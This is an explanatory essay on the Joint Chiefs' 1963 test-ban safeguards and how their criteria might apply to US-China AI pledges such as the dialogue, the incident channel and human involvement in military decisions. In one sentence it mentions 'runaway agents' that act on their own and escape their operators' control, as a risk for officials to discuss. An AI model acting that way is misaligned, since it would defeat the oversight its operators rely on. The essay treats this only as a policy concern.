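# Arms control safeguards as a guard against complacency: from the 1963 test ban to AI pledges

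## The four safeguards of 1963 and their later versions

In arms control, a safeguard is a commitment that a state makes to itself, within the terms of an agreement it is joining, to limit the risks of joining. This use of the term goes back to August 1963, when the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, set four such commitments as conditions for supporting the Limited Test Ban Treaty. They wanted the United States to keep testing nuclear weapons where the treaty allowed it, keep its weapons laboratories strong, stay ready to resume the tests it was giving up, and get better at monitoring the Soviet Union. American officials have since rewritten the safeguards several times for later treaties on nuclear testing. A government that exchanges promises about AI with a rival, as the United States and China might, would face the same worry that led to the original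 four, which is that after signing, a country stops doing things it never promised to stop.

### What the treaty banned and what it left alone

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). The American "Bravo" test of 1954 had the force of about 1,000 Hiroshima bombs and dropped radioactive dust, or fallout, on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. Radiation contributed to the death of one crew member. Fallout became a political issue around the world, and by late 1958 the three governments were negotiating in Geneva over a ban on all tests.

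The obstacle was underground testing. Others can detect an open-air test from far away by sampling the debris it throws into the wind, but a test in a deep shaft leaves mainly a tremor, and a small tremor looks much like a small earthquake. In the summer of 1958, a conference of scientific experts concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground ones down to five kilotons. American data released in January 1959 then wrongly suggested that telling underground tests from earthquakes was much harder than the experts had thought. Burr and Montford explain that Air Force analysts had overestimated how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union has, and that their work was so secret that nobody caught the mistake for years.

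Instruments could not settle every question, so inspectors would have to visit in person, but the two sides never agreed on how many visits to allow. The United States at first usually asked for 20 a year, then for 8 or 10, and President John F. Kennedy was willing to consider 6 or even 5. The Soviet Union offered 2 or 3. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, suspected the inspectors would be spies, and later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

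In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on a full test ban and settled for a partial one that needed no inspectors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise wrote in *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) that a ban would not require on-site verification if it still allowed underground tests. When Kennedy sent the treaty to the Senate on 8 August, he wrote in his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) that it "prohibits only those nuclear tests that we ourselves can police."

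The three governments had signed the treaty three days earlier. Under Article I, in the text held by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1964), each party agrees not to carry out any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. Underground explosions remain legal unless they send radioactive debris across the testing state's borders. The treaty doesn't limit how many weapons a state may build or how many it may test underground. A party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. In *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, Jacobson and Stein (1966) called the treaty the first major formal arms control agreement between the two sides in the Cold War. France and China did not join and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward.

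### What worried the Joint Chiefs

As late as April 1963 the Chiefs had argued that the United States could hold its lead "only through an energetic test program in all environments," and Burr and Montford judge that the Chiefs' opposition in Senate hearings would have doomed the administration's plans. By August the Chiefs had agreed to support the treaty. According to Walter Poole's official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for 1961 to 1964, the civilians considered winning that support one of the main achievements of General Maxwell Taylor, whom Kennedy had made chairman in October 1962. The statement the Chiefs adopted on 12 August was therefore probably the settlement of a long quarrel as well as a military appraisal.

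In the *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed the treaty against four criteria of their own and then considered its risks. They expected some harm even if both sides complied. The Soviet Union was ahead in very large, high-yield bombs, and the United States would not catch up without atmospheric tests. The United States was probably ahead in very small battlefield weapons, but the Soviet Union could close that gap by testing underground. Both sides would lose some knowledge of how nuclear explosions affect their surroundings, and neither could test its existing weapons under realistic conditions. The Chiefs considered these disadvantages acceptable. They had never placed much value on the largest bombs, and after taking account of weapon numbers and delivery systems, they judged the United States clearly ahead in its ability to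 wage strategic nuclear war.

They worried less about cheating than about an open break, in which the Soviet Union would abruptly renounce the treaty and carry out a full series of atmospheric tests, much as it had ended an informal pause in testing in 1961. A secret test in the air or under water would run a fairly high risk of detection, depending on its size, and a test in space would be costly and difficult. Whatever Moscow learned from secret tests would be "a relatively minor factor" in the military balance, provided the United States maintained adequate safeguards.

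Their "most serious reservations," however, came from their fear of "a euphoria in the West which will eventually reduce our vigilance" and make Americans and their allies less willing to keep paying for their common defence.

That danger arises at home, unlike the dangers of falling behind or being cheated. A treaty with the Soviet Union could not ensure that Congress would keep funding American laboratories, so any remedy had to be a commitment the United States made to itself. The Chiefs offered no evidence for their prediction and no way to tell reasonable relief from dangerous complacency. A sceptic could add that the remedy suited the institutions that had advised them. The Chiefs had consulted the Atomic Energy Commission, its field laboratories and the CIA, and the four safeguards meant steady work for laboratories, test sites and intelligence agencies. That does not make the fear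 wrong, but it is a reason to ask what risk each safeguard covers.

### The four safeguards one by one

The Chiefs lettered their safeguards (a) to (d). They did not pair them with particular risks, though the pairing is easy enough to draw.

Safeguard A was to keep testing underground, to add to knowledge and improve weapons in every area of military significance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the test programmes to be "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing." The safeguard addressed a risk that existed even if nobody cheated, since the Soviet Union would be testing underground too. It was something of a gamble in 1963. *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) observes that nobody yet knew how much could be learned from underground tests.

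Safeguard B was to maintain modern laboratories, with programmes in theoretical and exploratory nuclear technology that would attract and keep scientists. It was concerned more with people than with buildings. The treaty did not close laboratories or dismiss physicists, but physicists who expected the field to shrink could leave it, and young ones could choose another, without any government decision. Of the four safeguards, this one most directly addresses the fear of euphoria.

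Under Safeguard C, the United States would keep the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly. The Chiefs named two occasions for doing so, a Soviet breach of the treaty and a judgement that such tests had become essential to American security. The second could arise without any Soviet misconduct, but the United States would then have to leave the treaty before testing. Keeping ships, aircraft and a test site ready does not violate the treaty, which forbids explosions but not preparations for them.

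Safeguard D was to improve the country's ability to monitor the treaty and detect violations "within feasible and practical limits." It was the only safeguard that limited the effort required. It also covered more than compliance, since the Chiefs wanted to keep up their knowledge of "Sino-Soviet" nuclear activity in general, and China was not going to sign the treaty.

They concluded that "if adequate safeguards are established, the risks inherent in this treaty can be accepted," but did not say how much would be adequate. They thought the treaty was worth having for its political effects, above all the chance of a deeper split between Moscow and Beijing and a brake on the spread of nuclear weapons. The safeguards only reduced the risks enough that those gains could outweigh them.

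### Kennedy's letter and the Senate vote

Kennedy had promised all four safeguards in outline in his message of 8 August, before the Chiefs asked for them: active laboratories, underground testing, readiness to resume atmospheric tests and new means of detection. On 20 August a reporter asked him about the feeling in Congress that he might not carry out the safeguards vigorously enough. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that his message had come first, and listed what his government was already doing. It had conducted 97 underground tests in two years. He had met the directors of the two main weapons laboratories. The government had allocated $22 million to prepare Johnston Island, in the Pacific, for atmospheric tests, and two dredges were at work there.

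Senators wanted something firmer. Everett Dirksen, the Republican minority leader, described how they got it in the Congressional Record for 11 September. He had perhaps 40,000 letters in his office and a petition with 10,000 names against the treaty. At every committee hearing he attended, he noticed the same anxiety about whether the country would be ready if the Russians broke their word. He drafted a resolution for both houses of Congress to calm it, but dropped the idea because he decided that only the president's own assurance would do. He and Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader, spent 45 minutes with Kennedy. The president's letter, dated 10 September, reached Dirksen that evening, and he read it aloud to the Senate the next day.

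Dirksen described callers who were already alarmed, whereas the Chiefs expected the country to relax too much later on. The same promises had to address both concerns. In September 1963, the government used them to calm people by assuring them that it would stay vigilant. There is some tension between these purposes, because a public that trusts the assurances has less reason to keep checking whether the government is honoring them.

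In the letter, Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views on the Nuclear Test*, gave eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances." Four of them take over the safeguards, though not in the Chiefs' words, and the differences matter a little:

- On underground tests (his first point), "vigorously and diligently" replaces "aggressive," and Kennedy adds that the government will provide the equipment, staff and money. The Chiefs had not mentioned money. He also says that he hopes for a fuller ban some day, and that the tests will continue until then.
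- On readiness (his second), he promises a "posture of readiness" and claims the right to resume atmospheric testing "forthwith" if the Soviet Union tests in violation of the treaty. Dirksen told the Senate that he had insisted on this point himself.
- On detection (his third), the facilities will grow "as required." The Chiefs' wider interest in Soviet and Chinese nuclear work drops out.
- On laboratories (his seventh), Kennedy promises strong ones with a vigorous programme of weapons development, but leaves out the aim of attracting and keeping scientists. He adds a pledge that the Chiefs had not put among their four, to maintain forces able to destroy an aggressor even after a surprise attack.

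The remaining assurances dealt with the use of nuclear weapons in war, Soviet troops in Cuba, the status of East Germany, and peaceful nuclear explosions.

On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October. It is hard to determine how much the letter contributed to the Senate's approval. The Congressional Research Service considers it instrumental in securing Dirksen's support and, through him, the Senate's. New Zealand's Press (1963) reported that Dirksen expected the letter to be "extremely helpful" with senators who feared that the ban might favour Russia. In a debate preserved in the CIA file *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), Senator Vance Hartke cited the president's assurances on underground tests and readiness when he explained why he would vote yes.

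But Dirksen also gave reasons unrelated to the safeguards: his party's 1960 platform had called for an early agreement to end atmospheric tests, and rejecting the treaty would give Khrushchev a propaganda weapon. He and Mansfield were predicting a two-thirds majority before the letter came out. Burr and Montford credit years of antinuclear campaigning and the White House's efforts, which had won the treaty wide public approval. With 99 senators voting, the treaty needed 66 votes, so 15 of its supporters would have had to switch sides for it to fail. Dirksen might have been able to take that many with him, but nobody can show it. There is a stronger case that the safeguards mattered because the Joint Chiefs had made them a condition of their support. The treaty might well have passed without the letter, but it is hard to see it passing with the Chiefs testifying against it.

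### What counts as a safeguard

The Congressional Research Service defines safeguards as "unilateral measures consistent with the treaties" that the United States can take to strengthen its nuclear intelligence and weapons. The Arms Control Association's *1999 CTBT Safeguards* similarly defines them as measures in line with a treaty that a country can take alone to offset the disadvantages and risks it sees in signing. Because a country adopts safeguards on its own, the other side doesn't need to consent to them and has no standing to complain if they lapse. If the United States had let its laboratories decay after 1963, it would have broken a promise to its own Senate but not to the Soviet Union.

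A verification clause, by contrast, gives each party rights against the other, such as the right to place instruments on its territory, visit a site or demand data. The Limited Test Ban Treaty has no such clause. This made Safeguard D especially important, because it was a promise to build better American instruments, which the United States could do without the other parties' consent. Where a treaty does contain verification clauses, the safeguard supplements them. The 1990 version of Safeguard D begins "In conjunction with an effective verification program" and promises research into better monitoring.

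The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, also uses the word "safeguards" for international inspections, which check that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A safeguard of the 1963 kind is instead a state's own commitment, which no outside body checks. AI companies also use the word for filters and other protections that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, which are unrelated to the safeguards discussed here.

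A safeguard differs from a reservation, which changes what a state accepts under a treaty. Former President Dwight Eisenhower had used the word "reservation" in a letter to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and it bothered Dirksen enough that he made enquiries. Eisenhower turned out to want a firm assurance that the United States could still use its nuclear weapons in war. Kennedy gave that assurance in his fourth point, so nobody had to reopen the treaty text with Moscow.

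Much of the political attraction of safeguards is that senators can bargain over a package of them. Debating a treaty's merits, by contrast, changes few senators' minds because each side repeats its case, the Congressional Research Service argued. It added that opponents can use the same bargaining to demand so much that supporters no longer want the treaty.

The definition has some borderline cases. Kennedy's pledge about surviving a surprise attack was ordinary defence policy, which he would presumably have followed even without a treaty. A measure functions as a safeguard when there is some reason to think that the agreement itself might cause a government to neglect it.

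### How the wording changed

American officials returned to the four safeguards whenever the Senate took up another treaty on testing. They did so in 1990 for two agreements with the Soviet Union that capped underground explosions at 150 kilotons, and in 1997 and 1999 for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions.

Safeguard A changed the most. It was originally a promise to keep testing underground, but a later treaty forbade such tests. By 1997, stockpile stewardship, the programme that maintains weapons through experiments and computing instead of explosive tests, had replaced that promise. The aim also changed, from improving weapons (1963 and 1990) to confidence that existing ones are safe and reliable (1997 and 1999).

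Safeguard C shrank over time. President Gerald Ford reduced prompt readiness for atmospheric tests to a "basic capability" in 1976, and in 1993 Congress barred spending on atmospheric readiness altogether, leaving a general capability to resume whatever tests a treaty forbids. Safeguard B hardly changed, but its wording became slightly weaker in 1999. It had called for laboratory programmes that "will attract" scientists, and now called for programmes "designed to attract" them, which a programme can be even if its staff leave.

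Like the original, the later versions cover the entire nuclear programmes of other countries but only warhead research and development at home, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out. In 1963 there was little reason to mention factories, which were working hard to produce thousands of warheads, or missiles and submarines, which the country was building rapidly. By 2009 one production plant still relied on a steam plant from 1954, and no version of the safeguards had addressed it.

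The table summarizes each version. It labels the safeguards with the letters used in 1963 and 1990, which the Congressional Research Service also applies to the 1997 list. The Senate's 1999 text numbers the same items 1 to 6.

| Safeguard | 1963 | 1990 | 1997 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion | Joint Chiefs' condition for supporting the Limited Test Ban Treaty | Senate approval, 98 to 0, of two treaties capping underground tests | President Clinton's transmittal of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Amendment to the resolution of ratification for the same treaty, which the Senate then rejected |
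| A. Weapons work | "Comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests, to improve weapons | "Effective and continuing" underground tests within treaty limits, to improve weapons | Stockpile stewardship, for confidence in safety and reliability | As 1997 |
| B. Laboratories | Modern facilities and programmes that "will attract, retain" scientists | As 1963 | As 1963 | Programmes "designed to attract, retain" scientists |
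| C. Readiness | Facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests "promptly" | "Basic capability" to resume tests that treaties prohibit, if no longer bound | The same, for tests that the new treaty prohibits | As 1997 |
| D. Monitoring | Better capability to monitor the treaty and detect violations | Research to improve monitoring, alongside a verification programme | Continued research to improve monitoring | As 1997 |
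| E. Intelligence | Part of D: knowledge of "Sino-Soviet" nuclear activity | Separate item: nuclear arsenals and programmes worldwide | As 1990 | As 1990 |
| F. Withdrawal | None | None | President "would be prepared to withdraw" if officials can no longer certify a critical weapon type | Yearly certification; president "shall" consult the Senate and withdraw on finding tests necessary |

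## Deciding which AI pledges need a safeguard

Safeguards cost money, and some agreements carry so little risk that they hardly need any. Anyone designing safeguards should therefore first work out how the agreement could hurt a state that joins it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff did this in August 1963 before listing any safeguards, and their method suits AI pledges well, with one addition.

### The Joint Chiefs' four criteria

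The Chiefs decided that a limited test ban would be compatible with American security on four conditions:

- The Soviet Union must not have, or be able to gain, a significant lead in any militarily important area of nuclear weapons technology that the United States could not overcome under the treaty.
- Successful cheating must not seriously upset the balance of military power. The Chiefs assumed that Moscow would test in secret wherever it could do so with reasonable safety.
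- The United States must be able to withdraw without undue delay if it had reasonable evidence of a violation or if its national interests were in danger.
- If the treaty did not completely satisfy the conditions on Soviet advantage and on cheating, it must bring adequate gains elsewhere.

Those gains could not make up for a difficult exit, because the last condition covers only advantage and cheating.

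The treaty did not fully meet the criterion on Soviet advantage, because it would lock in the Soviet lead in high-yield bombs. The Soviet Union had also learned more about weapons effects by exploding such bombs, and it could get more power from a large bomb of a given weight. The Chiefs thought the two sides were about even at intermediate yields. They accepted the disadvantage at high yields because they believed that the megaton weapons the United States already had, or could still build, were powerful enough.

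The Chiefs also saw evidence of a Soviet lead in missile defence, but they reasoned differently about it. The American system did not depend on atmospheric tests, so the treaty would have little effect on the gap. The Chiefs were looking for leads that the treaty would lock in, and they did not treat a rival's other strengths as a reason to reject it.

Secret tests might have taught the Soviet Union more about weapons effects, missile defence and antisubmarine warfare. The Chiefs judged that this would matter little, provided there were adequate safeguards. The treaty therefore met their standard on cheating with the safeguards in place, but perhaps not without them. A government can apply the criteria to an AI pledge twice, first to the pledge alone and then to the pledge with its safeguards. If the results are the same, the pledge probably doesn't need the safeguards.

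The Joint Chiefs were satisfied with the test ban treaty's three months' notice for withdrawal. But an easy exit also helps a rival, and no clause could stop the Soviets from abruptly breaking the treaty, as the Chiefs feared they would.

The requirement for compensating gains is the loosest of the four criteria. The gains were political, and the Chiefs offered no way to weigh a quarrel between Moscow and Beijing against a lead in bomb design. A government that wants an agreement can usually find enough gains to justify it.

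Their fear of euphoria is not among the four questions. They treated relaxed military effort as a related matter, "but not as a criterion for the treaty itself." An agreement could therefore meet every condition and still make a country careless. Carelessness may be the main risk of AI pledges that restrict very little, so it should be a fifth question.

### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

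None of the AI pledges the two governments had made by early December 2026 is a treaty, and the governments describe some of them differently.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, mainly its military uses. According to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were mismatched because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the talks drifted into political and trade complaints. Later that year President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping both affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." MacCarthy and Schonander don't consider this a formal agreement. They think the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce a policy that each already favoured, and neither made its restraint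 depend on the other's.

Talks resumed under President Donald Trump. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed interest to April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that it would not publicly release its model Claude Mythos and that the model had found unknown weaknesses in software. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping such models away from "nonstate actors." Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

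The first round took place in September, during trade talks in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) places it within the two countries' regular economic and trade consultations, and CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* names Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng as the leads. Trade talks are an awkward setting because trade complaints had already helped spoil the Geneva meeting.

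Xi then made a state visit to Washington. In its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House announced two results:

- a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026";
- "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents."

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so a "super intelligence" dialogue need not concern only machines more capable than people. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. But the Chinese State Council's version, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), keeps the word "AI." The two texts nearly match otherwise, though the Chinese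 one puts the next exchange "in November."

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News saw no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Some compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

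According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in November to discuss AI risks such as runaway agents, which act on their own and escape their operators' control. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November he told an audience in New York that the coming meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology." Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to the same report.

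Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Bessent described the result to CNBC the next day, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes," and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions." Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." The first statement covers far more than the last.

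The Chinese account is even vaguer. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, the report by China's state news agency Xinhua, Yang and Wang (2026) write that Xi called on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI security risks and keep AI under human control at all times. They do not mention military decisions. They use the Chinese for "super intelligence" when paraphrasing Trump, but the ordinary word for AI when paraphrasing Xi. China may well accept what Bessent described, but it does not commit itself to that in the report. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

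It is not clear whether the dialogue met in November. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither Bessent's interview nor the Xinhua report mentions a separate session of officials, an exchange of testing methods or any rules for the incident channel. Officials may have met without announcing it. The understanding on military decisions is the only new AI pledge in these accounts, and it rests on Bessent's word. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two presidents also agreed to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship as a whole, which might later formalize some of this. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

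### What each side gives up and what a cheater could gain

The Chiefs' conditions on advantage and cheating reduce to two questions: what can each side no longer do, and what would one side gain by cheating while the other complied?

Neither country gives up any capability by joining the dialogue, and cheating would be hard. A government can still listen carefully while contributing little, and it might learn from a rival's testing methods which dangers the rival overlooks.

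The incident channel does not restrict any capability either. At most it creates a duty to warn, and even that is doubtful until the two sides agree on what counts as an incident. A government that kept quiet about a runaway agent would avoid embarrassment and protect secrets about its models. The other country would have less time to defend its networks. That could do serious damage, but it would not shift the balance of power as a secret weapons programme might.

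In the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, each leader ruled out letting a machine decide to use them. A state that secretly did so might be able to retaliate faster, or after an attack had killed its leaders. It would also run a greater risk of starting a nuclear war by accident, which is a good reason not to cheat. If MacCarthy and Schonander are right that each government adopted the policy for its own sake, a Chinese violation would give the United States no reason to follow suit, though it would still make the world more dangerous for Americans.

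The Shenzhen understanding is harder to classify because so much depends on its wording. If a human must take part in any military decision, the rule would cover a drone choosing its target and perhaps a defensive system that has seconds to fire at an incoming missile. A state that ignored the rule could fight faster than one that obeyed it, which might be a serious advantage. If the rule applies only to launching a major operation, the two governments have given up something neither is likely to want. The word "involved" is also open to argument, since an officer who approves a long list of targets each morning is involved in a sense, though a machine may have made most of the decisions.

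The United States and China have not agreed to limit how they develop AI. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, favours agreements that would put "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities." Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, instead proposes a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals are too ambitious for the current talks. They want experts to exchange information without the two sides trading concessions.

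A limit on training would put each side at far more risk than any existing pledge. Suppose Washington and Beijing capped training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. The leading country would have to stop at the cap while the other caught up. The Chiefs expected something similar with small nuclear weapons. But if the leader could keep models it had already trained above the cap, the other country would be unable to catch up, as the United States was with high-yield bombs. Each government could therefore object that the same cap favoured the other.

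A country would also gain more by cheating. If it secretly trained past the ceiling, it would have a model that its rival could not lawfully match, and it might use that model for hacking or weapons research. American companies already worry that restraint could leave them behind. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). His company was slowing down without any promise from China to do the same. A treaty could reduce the danger by binding Chinese developers too, if the United States could tell whether they were complying, which some people doubt.

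All the existing pledges meet the Chiefs' condition on withdrawal, because either government can simply stop honouring a political statement. But the other side gets no warning, whereas the 1963 treaty required three months' notice. How much this matters depends on what the other side would have to rebuild.

| Pledge | What each side gives up | What a cheater could gain | What the other side would need to rebuild after a sudden break |
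|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and testing (agreed) | No capability | Knowledge of the other side's methods for little in return | Nothing, though it loses a source of information |
| Incident channel (agreed) | No capability; perhaps some secrecy about accidents | Time, and protection from embarrassment | Its own means of learning about incidents, if it had neglected them |
| Human control of nuclear weapons use (affirmed in 2024) | The option of an automated launch decision | Faster or surer retaliation, at a higher risk of accidental war | Nothing, if it wants human control anyway |
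| Human involvement in military decisions (as Bessent described it) | Very little on the narrow reading; fast autonomous weapons on the broad one | Speed in combat, on the broad reading | Tested systems and trained crews, on the broad reading |
| Limit on training (proposed) | Models above the limit | A model that the other side may not build | Computing capacity, expert teams and lost months of work |

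### When readiness to resume is worth paying for

The United States had a reason to stay ready for atmospheric tests because the treaty banned them. If a pledge doesn't stop the country from doing anything, there is nothing to resume, and the government would do better to put its effort into monitoring and planning. This is plainly true of the dialogue and the incident channel, since the United States would have no suspended tests or training runs to restart if China stopped taking part.

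But what needs monitoring depends on the pledge. A dialogue has no violations to detect, so monitoring would mean watching China's AI programme itself, which American intelligence agencies would presumably do anyway. The incident channel is a better reason for a new commitment, because a government that expects its rival to warn it of trouble may put less effort into detecting trouble itself. The safeguard would be a promise to keep looking for foreign AI incidents as if the channel did not exist.

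Planning probably matters more here, and it doesn't require Chinese consent. The United States could decide which events would lead it to use the channel, who has the authority to send an alert, and what it would do in the first hours after receiving one. It could also plan for an alert that turns out to be false, or for a Chinese denial when its own evidence points to an accident in China. Bessent wants the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems," but the channel will do little to prevent one if the person who answers has no instructions.

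For the Shenzhen understanding, the conclusion holds only on the narrow reading. On the broad reading, each side gives up weapons that can act without a person, and a country might want to be able to bring them back if the other broke its promise. Part of that readiness would take little work, since a system that waits for human approval might need only a software change to act without it. But for the same reason, China could abandon its promise overnight without building anything that a satellite could see, and American commanders would have to plan for that possibility.

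The main expense would be confirming that the systems work. Crews cannot be confident in a weapon they have never tested without human control, but such a test would look much like a violation. The 1963 treaty avoided this problem by banning explosions but not preparations for them. Neither Bessent nor Xinhua has drawn a similar line between using autonomous weapons and preparing to use them. Before paying for readiness, the United States would have to decide which tests its promise allows, and it would be wise to tell China what it decides.

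The fifth question, about carelessness, applies even to a pledge that restricts nothing. So far there is little sign that talking to China has made Washington less wary of it or produced anything like the euphoria of 1963. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. After the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together."

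A government that can point to a dialogue and a hotline may become careless about AI accidents, feeling less pressure to test models at home or to prepare for an emergency. When asked in late September whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, Guo Jiakun welcomed more exchanges with the United States but said that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In early December the channel between the two governments was only ten weeks old, too new to tell whether it has made either of them less careful.

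The pledges may also become stricter. MacCarthy and Schonander, who want nothing like arms control at present, accept that red lines and limits on releasing models might enter the talks once the two sides trust each other more. The United States does not yet need to build the ability to resume activities that nobody has asked it to stop. It should go back to the Chiefs' criteria as soon as a draft names something that either side must give up, because building that ability would take time.

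## Continuing the work the agreement still allows

The Joint Chiefs' first safeguard was a promise to keep testing underground, and the United States kept it for 29 years. The last American test took place in September 1992, and stockpile stewardship then replaced the safeguard. By then both superpowers had learned a great deal from underground tests, and critics had good reason to say that the treaty did little to slow the arms race. A country that limits its AI training would also have to decide which work to continue, and that decision would be harder.

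### Testing before and after 1963

By the end of 1962 the United States had carried out 300 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 221, according to the yearly counts in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. From 1964 until they stopped testing, the United States carried out another 683 and the Soviet Union another 494. About two thirds of their tests came after a treaty in which they pledged to seek an end to testing.

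The Soviet Union had hardly ever tested underground before 1963. *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006* lists 2 Soviet underground tests before that year, compared with 89 American ones.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Tests to the end of 1962 | 300 | 221 |
| Underground tests to the end of 1962 | 89 | 2 |
| Tests in 1963 | 47 | 0 |
| Tests from 1964 to the last one | 683 (to 1992) | 494 (to 1990) |
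| Average per year, 1953–1962 | 27 | 22 |
| Average per year, 1964–1973 | 39 | 17 |

Over these ten-year periods, testing sped up in the United States and slowed down in the Soviet Union. The earlier averages include a pause in testing by both countries from November 1958 to September 1961, and heavy testing just before and after it. The two countries never again came near their combined total of 175 tests in 1962. The treaty didn't push testing to a new peak, but it didn't reduce it much either.

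From 1964 to 1970 the United States tested nearly three times as often as the Soviet Union, 314 times to 110. After 1970 the Soviet Union tested slightly more, 384 times to 369. The early American lead probably came partly from a head start in underground testing and partly from the promise to be "aggressive," but we can't tell from these counts how much each contributed.

### What the underground tests taught

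By 1971 the Pentagon thought the gamble on underground tests had succeeded. Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, said the tests since 1963 had given the country fairly reliable knowledge of how vulnerable missiles were during launch and re-entry. Without the tests, in words quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the submarine-launched Poseidon missile and the land-based Minuteman III might have been "a fraction as effective" against defended targets, and an effective defense against incoming missiles would most likely have been impossible.

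The knowledge about vulnerability is the most telling of these gains, because the Chiefs had expected the treaty to deprive both sides of knowledge about weapons effects. The tests also grew in size, and by 1971 the United States was setting off multi-megaton explosions underground in Alaska and the Soviet Union was doing the same in the Arctic.

As scientists learned more from underground tests, they had less need for atmospheric ones. The Congressional Research Service gives this as one reason President Ford cut back readiness for atmospheric tests in 1976, along with the cost and probable public opposition to such tests. The first safeguard, continued underground testing, therefore made the ban easier to keep.

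Walske, however, had a programme to defend when he testified in July 1971 to a Senate subcommittee considering a full test ban. Some of the benefits he described lost much of their value within a year, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences to two sites each, with at most 100 missiles per site. Poseidon missiles then had few defended targets to penetrate, and the United States had given up any large defence of its own.

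A speaker in the Congressional Record had made this argument while those limits were still under negotiation. The speaker argued that with limits on missile defence, the United States would never have needed the Poseidon missile and would have saved about $4 billion, but had deployed it "because technology was available." The speaker also feared that the country's rush to put several separately aimed warheads on each missile might have made that technology impossible to negotiate away.

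### Whether the safeguard prolonged the arms race

Burr and Montford write that the treaty helped both superpowers develop nuclear arms by making underground tests routine. This is hard to dispute, since improving weapons was the safeguard's stated purpose. Few of the tests were needed to keep old weapons working. According to a 1971 staff report that Senator Edmund Muskie (1973) placed in the Congressional Record, the Defense Department could name only five principal cases since the mid-1950s in which a nuclear test had been integral to correcting a stockpiled warhead.

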